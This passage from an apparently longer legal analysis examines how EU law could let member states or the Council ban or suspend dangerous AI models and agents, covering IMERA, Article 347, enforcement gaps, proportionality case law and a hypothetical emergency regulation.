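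The government's best argument would be that the Act's national procedures may not cover a general coding agent, however dangerous it is. If EU law has not fully regulated the matter, the treaty's ordinary exceptions for public security still apply. In *Campus Oil* (1984), the Court accepted that Ireland could in principle make fuel importers buy up to 35% of their supplies from a state-owned refinery, because a country that ran out of oil could not function. A government could similarly defend a temporary AI ban if it needed the ban to keep the electricity on. The Commission would answer that the Act gives it alone the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which suggests that Parliament and the Council wanted one decision for the whole EU. The Commission's argument is probably stronger, unless it had failed to deal with an imminent attack.

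A government can stop using AI in its own operations without permission. Where the state runs the hospitals, railways and electricity grid, this could halt a substantial amount of AI use.

### National bans during an IMERA emergency

National governments would have less freedom once the Council activated IMERA's emergency mode. Moberg points out that at least 15 of them would have to vote to limit their own powers, and that the limits would take precedence even over a state of emergency under a national constitution.

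Article 20 of IMERA mostly restates existing law. National measures taken in response to the emergency must be justified, proportionate and non-discriminatory, and governments must remove them once they no longer are. Article 21 contains outright prohibitions, several of which could affect AI:

- measures with no time limit
- bans on exporting crisis-relevant goods or services to other member states
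- restrictions on providing or receiving services across borders, if they disrupt the supply of crisis-relevant goods or services or make a shortage worse
- discrimination between companies based on which member state they are based in

Much of this list is a response to March 2020, when Germany banned the export of masks and France requisitioned them while Italian hospitals were running out.

Suppose a major American provider stopped serving Europe and the Council listed AI services as crisis-relevant in response. Article 21 would then prevent France from reserving the models of Mistral, a Paris-based AI developer, for French customers, as it is meant to. But it would also make it hard for France to shut the models down for safety reasons. If Spanish hospitals had come to depend on them, the French order would restrict a cross-border service and create a shortage, and Article 21 has no exception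 for dangerous services.

The treaty's ordinary exceptions would not help a member state much. Parliament and the Council call the prohibited restrictions "manifestly disproportionate" in IMERA's preamble and want them judged against the regulation instead of the treaty. IMERA could therefore stop a government from restricting the deployment of an AI model it considered dangerous.

This could happen even if AI were not on the list. If the Council listed only network equipment, and a manufacturer in Poland needed a German company's AI service to make it, a German ban on that service could disrupt the supply of a listed product.

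| National measure | Normal times | Emergency mode, with AI services listed |
|---|---|---|
| The army or a ministry stops using a model | Allowed | Allowed |
| A ban on serving customers in other member states | Very hard to justify | Prohibited |
| A temporary ban on all use of a model | Allowed only through powers in EU law, or perhaps for urgent public security reasons | Prohibited if it restricts cross-border services and causes a shortage |
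| The same ban with no end date | Harder to justify | Prohibited |

Moberg notes that Articles 20 and 21 apply to measures taken in response to an internal market emergency. A determined government could still argue that it was responding to a dangerous model, not to the state of the single market. Moberg concedes that this reading would make Article 21 ineffective, and it is hard to believe that Parliament and the Council intended it. On the same reading, the articles would not have covered the border closures of 2020, which were a response to a virus and are the main reason IMERA exists.

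The government has a better argument if its ban was already in force when the emergency began. Article 21 requires states to refrain from "introducing" certain measures, so it may not cover existing ones. This could matter in the warning case, where the first few national bans might lead the Council to activate emergency mode. Article 21 would then stop other governments from introducing similar bans, while the first bans would have to meet only the milder test in Article 20.

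The other member states might not hear about a ban through IMERA, because Article 23 requires governments to report emergency measures to the Commission and to one another only if those measures restrict the movement of people. However, an older directive requires governments to notify draft rules on online services and normally to wait three months before adopting them. They can skip the wait in urgent cases, but if they fail to notify a rule as required, companies can ignore it.

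The Council could prevent most of these conflicts by choosing what to list. For instance, it could list AI services for hospitals and leave out a model that several governments wanted to ban.

### Security exceptions and Article 347

A government that had lost the argument about Article 21 would probably invoke IMERA's reservation for national security and law and order. Article 21 prohibits certain measures outright, while the reservation leaves governments free to protect the state, so the two are hard to reconcile. If the Court followed its earlier cases, it would expect evidence of a specific threat. A short ban on a model that foreign spies were using to enter military networks would have a good chance of being upheld, but a ban based on general worries about public order would not, since a government can describe almost any crisis measure as keeping order.

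The last resort is Article 347 TFEU. It requires member states to consult one another about measures they may have to take in a war, in serious international tension that threatens war, or in "serious internal disturbances affecting the maintenance of law and order". It is part of the treaty, so IMERA cannot override it.

The Court has never interpreted the article. Bellenghi notes that only the Court's Advocates General have discussed it, and that the article's special procedure, in which the judges hear the case in private, has been used only once. The Commission started that case against Greece in 1994, over its trade embargo on what is now North Macedonia, and later withdrew it. Advocate General Francis Jacobs thought that an internal disturbance would have to come close to a total collapse of internal security for the article to apply.

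A long blackout with widespread looting might meet that standard. So might an AI-assisted attack on several countries that looked like the start of a war, although the tension would then be international. A warning about a model's abilities would not be enough without evidence that a hostile state was preparing to use the model.

### Who would switch the model off

An EU regulation binds companies directly, without any implementing national law. A large provider would probably comply by blocking its European customers itself, as Anthropic did with all its customers after the American order in June, so national officials would have almost nothing to do.

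They would matter much more for everyone else the halt covered. A hosting firm might keep offering a copy of a model whose weights are public, or a bank might ignore a ban on AI in payment systems. The EU has no police force that could enter a data centre and disconnect the servers. National regulators, police and courts would have to do that under their own procedures, and the Council would probably leave the penalties to national law as well. An inspector might be able to seize equipment immediately in one country but need a judge's approval in another. Some countries would also have few people who knew what to look for. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the AI Act.

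A national constitutional court could open a larger gap in enforcement. Germany's Constitutional Court claims the right to reject EU acts that clearly exceed the EU's powers. As Chamon recounts on Verfassungsblog, the court was not convinced that the pandemic recovery fund dealt only with the pandemic's effects, but held that the EU had not manifestly exceeded its powers. An AI suspension that looked like a public safety measure would invite the same challenge. If the court rejected the suspension, German authorities could no longer enforce it, even though under EU law only the Court of Justice can annul an EU act.

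### When governments do not comply

The gas savings of 2022 show that uneven compliance is sometimes harmless. Between August 2022 and March 2023, the EU as a whole used about 18% less gas than its five-year average, beating the 15% target. Finland cut its consumption by more than half, while several countries missed the target and Malta used more gas than before. These shortfalls did little damage because the gas Finland saved was available to others.

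When a dangerous AI model is banned, strict enforcement in some member states cannot make up for a failure to enforce the ban in another. If 26 countries disconnect the model but a data centre in the 27th keeps running a copy, attackers can rent access there.

A limit on the electricity that AI uses would be more like the gas target. In the energy crisis of 2026, the Commission again told governments to cut gas demand, according to Euronews' *EU tells EU countries to cut gas demand amid rising supply concerns* (2026). It also wanted the power to order cuts in electricity use, according to Euronews' *Brussels seeks power to order electricity demand cuts in energy crisis* (2026). If governments could choose who had to use less, as they could in 2022, some would surely spare their data centres. The EU might still save enough electricity overall, but AI companies could move work to data centres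 in those countries.

Open refusal by member states is a more serious problem. In 2015 the Council adopted emergency decisions under Article 78(3), the asylum clause, to move up to 160,000 asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Governments took in about 35,000. Poland offered 100 places and took nobody, the Czech Republic took 12 people, and Hungary never offered a place. Poland and Hungary argued that they were protecting law and order and internal security, while the Czech Republic argued that the scheme did not work. The Court rejected both arguments in April 2020, two and a half years after the decisions had expired. It held that the decisions already allowed a country to turn away dangerous individuals, and that a government could not ignore the decisions just because it considered them ineffective.

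The Court can act faster and impose daily fines, but a government may prefer paying to complying. In May 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining lignite at Turów, near the Czech border, while it considered a complaint about the mine's effect on groundwater. Poland answered that closing the mine would endanger its electricity supply, and kept mining even after the Court fined it €500,000 a day. The Commission eventually deducted about €68 million from Poland's EU funds to collect the fines. A government whose hospitals and tax offices depended on a suspended AI model might also accept fines to keep using it.

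Governments can also keep restrictions in place for longer than EU law allows. Gyeney's *The Exception that Proves the Rule* reports that Austria, Denmark, France, Germany and Sweden have continually renewed checks at their internal borders since 2015, for reasons including migration, terrorism and the pandemic. The Court ruled in 2022 that a state may not extend such checks beyond six months unless it faces a new threat, but a government could still start again with a new reason. A national AI ban could last for years in the same way, particularly since governments could keep citing more capable models as new reasons.

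## How narrow a Union-wide suspension would have to be

Even with the right legal basis and the support of every government, a suspension would be unlawful if it were disproportionate. Every EU measure has to be proportionate, and the courts check this in three steps. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve its aim. It must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would work. The harm it causes must also not be excessive compared with what it achieves.

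The Court of Justice applies the same test in an emergency, but takes the urgency into account when it assesses proportionality. The European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to depart from some rights when a war or similar emergency threatens the life of the nation, but Bellenghi finds no general regime of this kind in EU law.

### The rights at stake

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has the same legal force as the treaties. For an AI company, its most important provision is Article 16, the freedom to conduct a business, which also protects firms that have built products on a suspended model. Article 17 protects property but would probably help less, because the company would keep its model and the Court held in a 1994 case about banana imports that a market share is not property.

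Users could rely on Article 11, which protects freedom of expression and the right to receive information. They would have a stronger case if the order cut off a chatbot they used for research and writing than if it only stopped an agent from booking their flights. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy in court.

The EU may restrict the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and freedom of expression only if the restriction has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, serves a recognised public interest and is proportionate. Companies that challenge such restrictions often lose. MLex's *EU law allows Italian cap on renewable power revenues, top court finds* (2026) reports that the Court let Italy cap what some renewable power producers earned during the energy crisis, provided that the cap did not harm investment in renewable energy.

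### Urgent restrictions that courts have upheld or struck down

The closest example of an overnight shutdown is the EU's ban on Russian state media, which the Council adopted on 1 March 2022, five days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ban rested on sanctions powers rather than Article 122, but the Charter conditions are the same. The French channel RT France challenged the ban, and the EU General Court upheld it in *RT France v Council* (2022).

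The judges examined what the channel had broadcast in the first days of the invasion and agreed that it had justified the attack. They found the essence of its rights intact because the ban was temporary and reversible, and because RT France could still do research and interviews and sell its programmes outside the EU. They also rejected several milder options. A warning banner would have had little effect, and nobody could realistically filter out particular content from a rolling news channel. RT France said the ban would bankrupt it, but the judges saw no evidence of an imminent risk, partly because the Russian state funded its owner. (The channel announced its closure in January 2023, after France had frozen its accounts under later sanctions.)

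According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022), the judges also found that RT France, as a wholly state-funded broadcaster supporting the war, could have foreseen such a ban. An AI company would have a better argument that it could not have foreseen a suspension, since Article 122(1) does not mention software. The Council could reply that providers should already know from the AI Act that the EU may restrict their models.

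RT France was the source of the harm, whereas an AI provider whose customers include attackers is more like the three Dutch internet providers in the EU General Court's *A2B Connect and Others v Council* (2025), which objected to having to block the Russian outlets. The judges accepted that the Council may impose even considerable burdens on companies that bear no responsibility for a crisis, if the aim is important enough. But they stressed that the providers could still give their customers access to everything else. An AI company would be in a similar position if it had to switch off one function, but not if it had to close its whole service.

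The Dutch companies could not rely on their customers' freedom of expression either, because a company can normally invoke only its own rights. A person who wanted to defend the right to use an AI agent would have to bring a separate case.

In 1976 the Council tried to reduce an enormous surplus of skimmed-milk powder by making animal-feed producers buy some of it at about three times its value as feed. The Court struck the scheme down a year later in *Bela-Mühle*, because the burden fell unfairly on some farmers and the Council had not needed such a high price to get rid of the powder. An AI company could cite this judgment if it had to suspend its service while a rival with an equally capable model kept operating.

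### Acting before the evidence is complete

Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk while scientists are still unsure how large it is. In March 1996 the British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal brain disease in humans, and a week later the Commission banned exports of British beef. The Court upheld the ban in 1998. As Bellenghi explains, the uncertainty influenced how the judges assessed whether the ban was suitable and necessary. Britain had suggested milder alternatives, but the judges did not consider the ban unnecessary, given how serious and urgent the risk was.

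Even a precautionary suspension would need evidence. In *Pfizer* (2002), the General Court upheld a Council ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, but said that the institutions cannot act on conjecture and need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. In the warning case, a test in which a model broke into a realistic copy of a power company's network would be a good start, but a general worry that AI is becoming too powerful would not be enough.

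The precautionary principle covers risks to health and the environment. Bellenghi finds that it does not currently extend to financial stability or energy security, which makes it harder to use with Article 122. A warning about a deadly pathogen fits the principle well but is hard to present as an economic situation. A warning about the payment system is easier to present that way, but the principle is hard to apply to it. This matters less in practice, because Bellenghi also finds that the Court has been similarly lenient in other emergencies. When the Council relocated asylum seekers in 2015, for example, the Court let it provide in advance for the crisis spreading to other countries. A long power cut would also directly endanger health, which the principle covers.

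In the cyberattack case, the damage is obvious, but it may be unclear which customers are the attackers. The Court faced a similar problem in *Nordic Info* (2023), which concerned Belgium's travel restrictions during the pandemic. It allowed Belgium broad discretion over border checks, partly because officials could not tell in advance which travellers were coming from high-risk areas. In the first hours, an AI provider might find it just as hard to tell which customers are attacking. As investigators identify the attackers' accounts, that difficulty becomes a weaker reason for suspending everyone else.

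### A hypothetical regulation

Suppose attackers have cut off electricity in three member states and card payments in two of them. Computer logs show that the attackers used commercial AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on other computer systems without a person approving each step. The Council decides to suspend such agents under Article 122(1). The following clauses are invented, on the assumption that the conditions for using Article 122 are met.

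1. Economic finding: The attacks have deprived more than five million people in at least three member states of electricity or payments for over 24 hours. The attackers used publicly available AI agents, and suspending these agents would limit further losses.
2. Systems covered: No company may offer the public in the EU an autonomous agent that runs on a listed general-purpose model. The Commission lists every model that reaches a set score in a named test of hacking ability. Chatbots remain available, as do agents that ask a person to approve each action.
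3. Exemptions: Hospitals, emergency services, and electricity, water and payment companies may keep using the agents. So may verified cyber defenders and contractors working for any of these organisations.
4. Duration: The suspension ends after three months. The Council may extend it once, for up to three months, on the basis of new evidence.
5. Review: Every two weeks, the Commission publishes a report on the attacks and on the harm the suspension is doing. It must lift the suspension early if the suspension is no longer helping.
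6. Remedy: The Commission gives each provider written reasons within 48 hours of listing its model, and answers objections within five working days. Providers can also go to court. Customers cannot claim damages from a provider for obeying the regulation.

A provider would probably accept the figures in the economic finding but deny that its agents had much to do with them. The attackers might have used an agent only to sort stolen passwords, which many other programs can do. The Council's best reply would be a record of what the agents did. Some providers keep such records. Anthropic, for example, retains customer data from its Fable model for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. The provider's argument would fail if the records showed agents breaking into power companies' networks, but the Council would have no good reason to suspend anything if they showed only minor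 help.

The Council would also need to show that it had not just chosen its figures to fit the crisis. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point to the EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms, which use measurable thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients, over 24 hours of disruption, effects in at least two member states and losses above €100,000. These thresholds only determine when a firm must report an incident, so a suspension would need far higher ones, but the Council could measure the same things.

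The choice of models would lead to arguments about equal treatment. A company just above the cutoff score would lose its agents, while a competitor just below it gained customers. Energy companies have already raised this kind of complaint about an Article 122 measure. According to OGEL, the Belgian case about biomass also concerns whether the 2022 revenue cap is compatible with the Charter's equality rules. The Council could answer that every threshold separates similar cases, and that a test of hacking ability is at least related to the danger. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. That threshold would be simpler to apply, but it is a weaker indicator of whether a model can break into a network.

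The exemptions could easily be too narrow. Many people who fix security flaws are volunteers or work for small firms that no official list would include. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that when the American order cut off Anthropic's models in June, more than 100 security experts signed an open letter within a week asking the US government to restore access. Anthropic had disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably separate customers by nationality, and exemptions would fail in the same way if a provider could not verify who qualified. But a generous list would also be risky, since attackers need to steal only one exempt login.

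The best way to exempt defenders from a suspension is to verify them before a crisis. The German Marshall Fund describes a Commission action plan of July 2026 that aims to create structured ways for organisations to get secure access to advanced AI. The checks for that access could also produce a list of exempt users. Providers could then watch the exempt accounts for attempts to enter networks the account holder does not own.

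Critics would say that a three-month suspension could easily end up lasting three years. The ban on Russian media was supposed to run until July 2022, but the Council kept renewing it. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom's *RT France v. Council* cites two legal scholars who object to the judges calling the ban temporary when it was to last until the aggression against Ukraine ended. In *A2B Connect*, however, the EU General Court held that later renewals did not make the original ban any less temporary, because it judges a measure on the facts at the time of adoption. A company would therefore have to challenge each extension separately. The draft avoids much of this dispute by allowing only one extension, although the Council could still adopt a new regulation afterwards.

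Regular reviews are only useful if they are quick and well informed. The 2022 regulation that created the windfall levy also required reviews, but the second and final one, the European Commission's *Report on Chapter III of Council Regulation (EU) No 2022/1854* (2025), came out more than two and a half years after the regulation. That delay is acceptable for a tax on past profits but far too long for a suspended service. The Commission could get information faster from providers that follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that the code sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

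Those reports might still leave out failed attacks. Gomez and colleagues find that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly requires harm to have occurred already. If an attack failed because the attackers had lost their agent, it might never be reported, although it would be the best evidence reviewers could have that the suspension was working. The regulation should require providers and power companies to report near misses as well.

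A provider could also complain that it had no hearing before losing part of its business. The Council would rely on *RT France*, where the broadcaster had no hearing either. Elvinger Hoss' *EU General Court confirms certain sanctions in the context of Ukrainian crisis*, a law firm's summary, explains that the judges accepted this because the situation was extremely urgent and a hearing would have made the ban less effective. That reasoning covers the first days of an attack, but it does not excuse the Commission from hearing the provider afterwards, especially since the courts are too slow to help. The *RT France* judgment was unusually quick, yet it came almost five months after the ban, by which time a three-month suspension would be over.

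This is why the draft requires written reasons and a fast reply to objections. Anthropic said in June that it had received only verbal evidence of the problem behind the American order, although it also said governments should be able to block unsafe AI through a fair and transparent legal process.

### Whether the suspension would stop the attackers

The draft's most serious weakness is that many attackers could simply avoid it:

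| How the attackers run their agents | Would the draft stop them? |
|---|---|
| An account with a listed provider, inside the EU | Yes, until they get access elsewhere |
| An account with the same provider, outside the EU | No |
| A stolen login from an exempt organisation | No, until the provider notices |
| An open-weight model on a European hosting service | Only if the model is listed and the hosting company complies |
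| An open-weight model on their own computers | No |

A measure can be legally suitable even if some people evade it. Dutch internet providers pointed out that users could still reach Russia Today's website everywhere in the EU, and the General Court replied that difficulties in applying the ban did not make it unsuitable. A broadcasting ban can still work if most viewers don't bother to look for another way to watch. But a suspension of AI agents can fail if even one skilled group evades it, and such a group is much more likely than an ordinary user to find a way to do so.

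Attackers could also turn to models that a suspension cannot reach. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can already do most of what Fable 5 does, so users can get advanced AI that American export controls don't cover. An EU suspension would have the same gap if attackers had already downloaded a model of that quality. An AI company could argue that power companies should fix their own systems before the Council took useful tools away from everyone else.

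The Council could reply that fixing those systems takes weeks, and that the most capable models make the attackers more dangerous in the meantime. There is some evidence for this, as the German Marshall Fund considers the Chinese models unlikely to match Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 in the near term. Attackers who lost access to a model of that class would have to use a weaker one, which could matter if the target was well defended.

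This advantage may be small and short-lived, though. Mythos 5 was not on general sale in June, so the gap was already narrower for the publicly offered models that the draft covers. AI Frontiers argued at the time that open models were only months behind. By the end of a three-month suspension, attackers might be able to download a model about as good as the weakest ones on the list. The case for extending the suspension would then be weaker than the case for imposing it, even if the attacks continued.

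Most of the listed providers would be based outside the EU. The large ones have European offices and customers, so they would probably comply with the order. But the draft covers only what they offer in the EU, and an attacker with an account outside the EU would keep using the same agent. The Council could try to suspend the agents worldwide. In 2019 the Court accepted that EU law does not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove unlawful posts worldwide, within the limits of international law. Shutting down a lawful service for people in the United States and India to protect European power grids would be a much bigger step.

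Even a suspension limited to the EU could cause a trade dispute, because it would mainly affect American companies. World Trade Organization rules on services allow restrictions for public order if there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and the draft's test score applies to companies from every country. AI companies generally cannot rely on these rules in the EU courts, so US retaliation would be a greater risk than losing a case there.

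### Narrower orders

A company challenging the regulation would have a stronger case if it proposed a milder measure. The Dutch internet providers did not name one that would have worked as well, and the judges held this against them. By contrast, Lammers and Kuźniacki, in *The EU Solidarity Contribution and a More Proportional Alternative*, question whether the windfall levy was proportionate and suggest a replacement. AI companies know their own systems better than the Council does, so they could probably offer several alternatives.

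Providers could close the accounts that investigators have linked to the attacks and warn one another about them. They could also check customers' identities before letting agents use hacking tools. Or the Council could order providers to stop their agents from connecting to the networks of European electricity and payment companies without the owner's permission, wherever the customer is. This order would inconvenience almost nobody. Unlike the suspension, it would also reach attackers who use a listed provider from outside the Union.

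Attackers could still get round such a block, for example by going through someone else's computer or by having the agent write a program and running it themselves. Providers would also need time to build the block. In the first days, the Council could therefore argue, as it did with RT France, that partial measures would not work. That argument would weaken each week, because a company that already monitors its agents can filter what they do far more easily than a regulator can filter live television.

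The draft would be easier to defend if three months were the maximum and each provider could leave the list sooner. A company that showed it could block attacks on the protected networks would be allowed to offer its agents again, perhaps after two weeks. The Commission would need to judge whether the controls worked, and it might be too cautious or too slow. But a court would be more likely to accept the suspension as necessary, because the Council would no longer keep a service offline once a less harmful solution was available.
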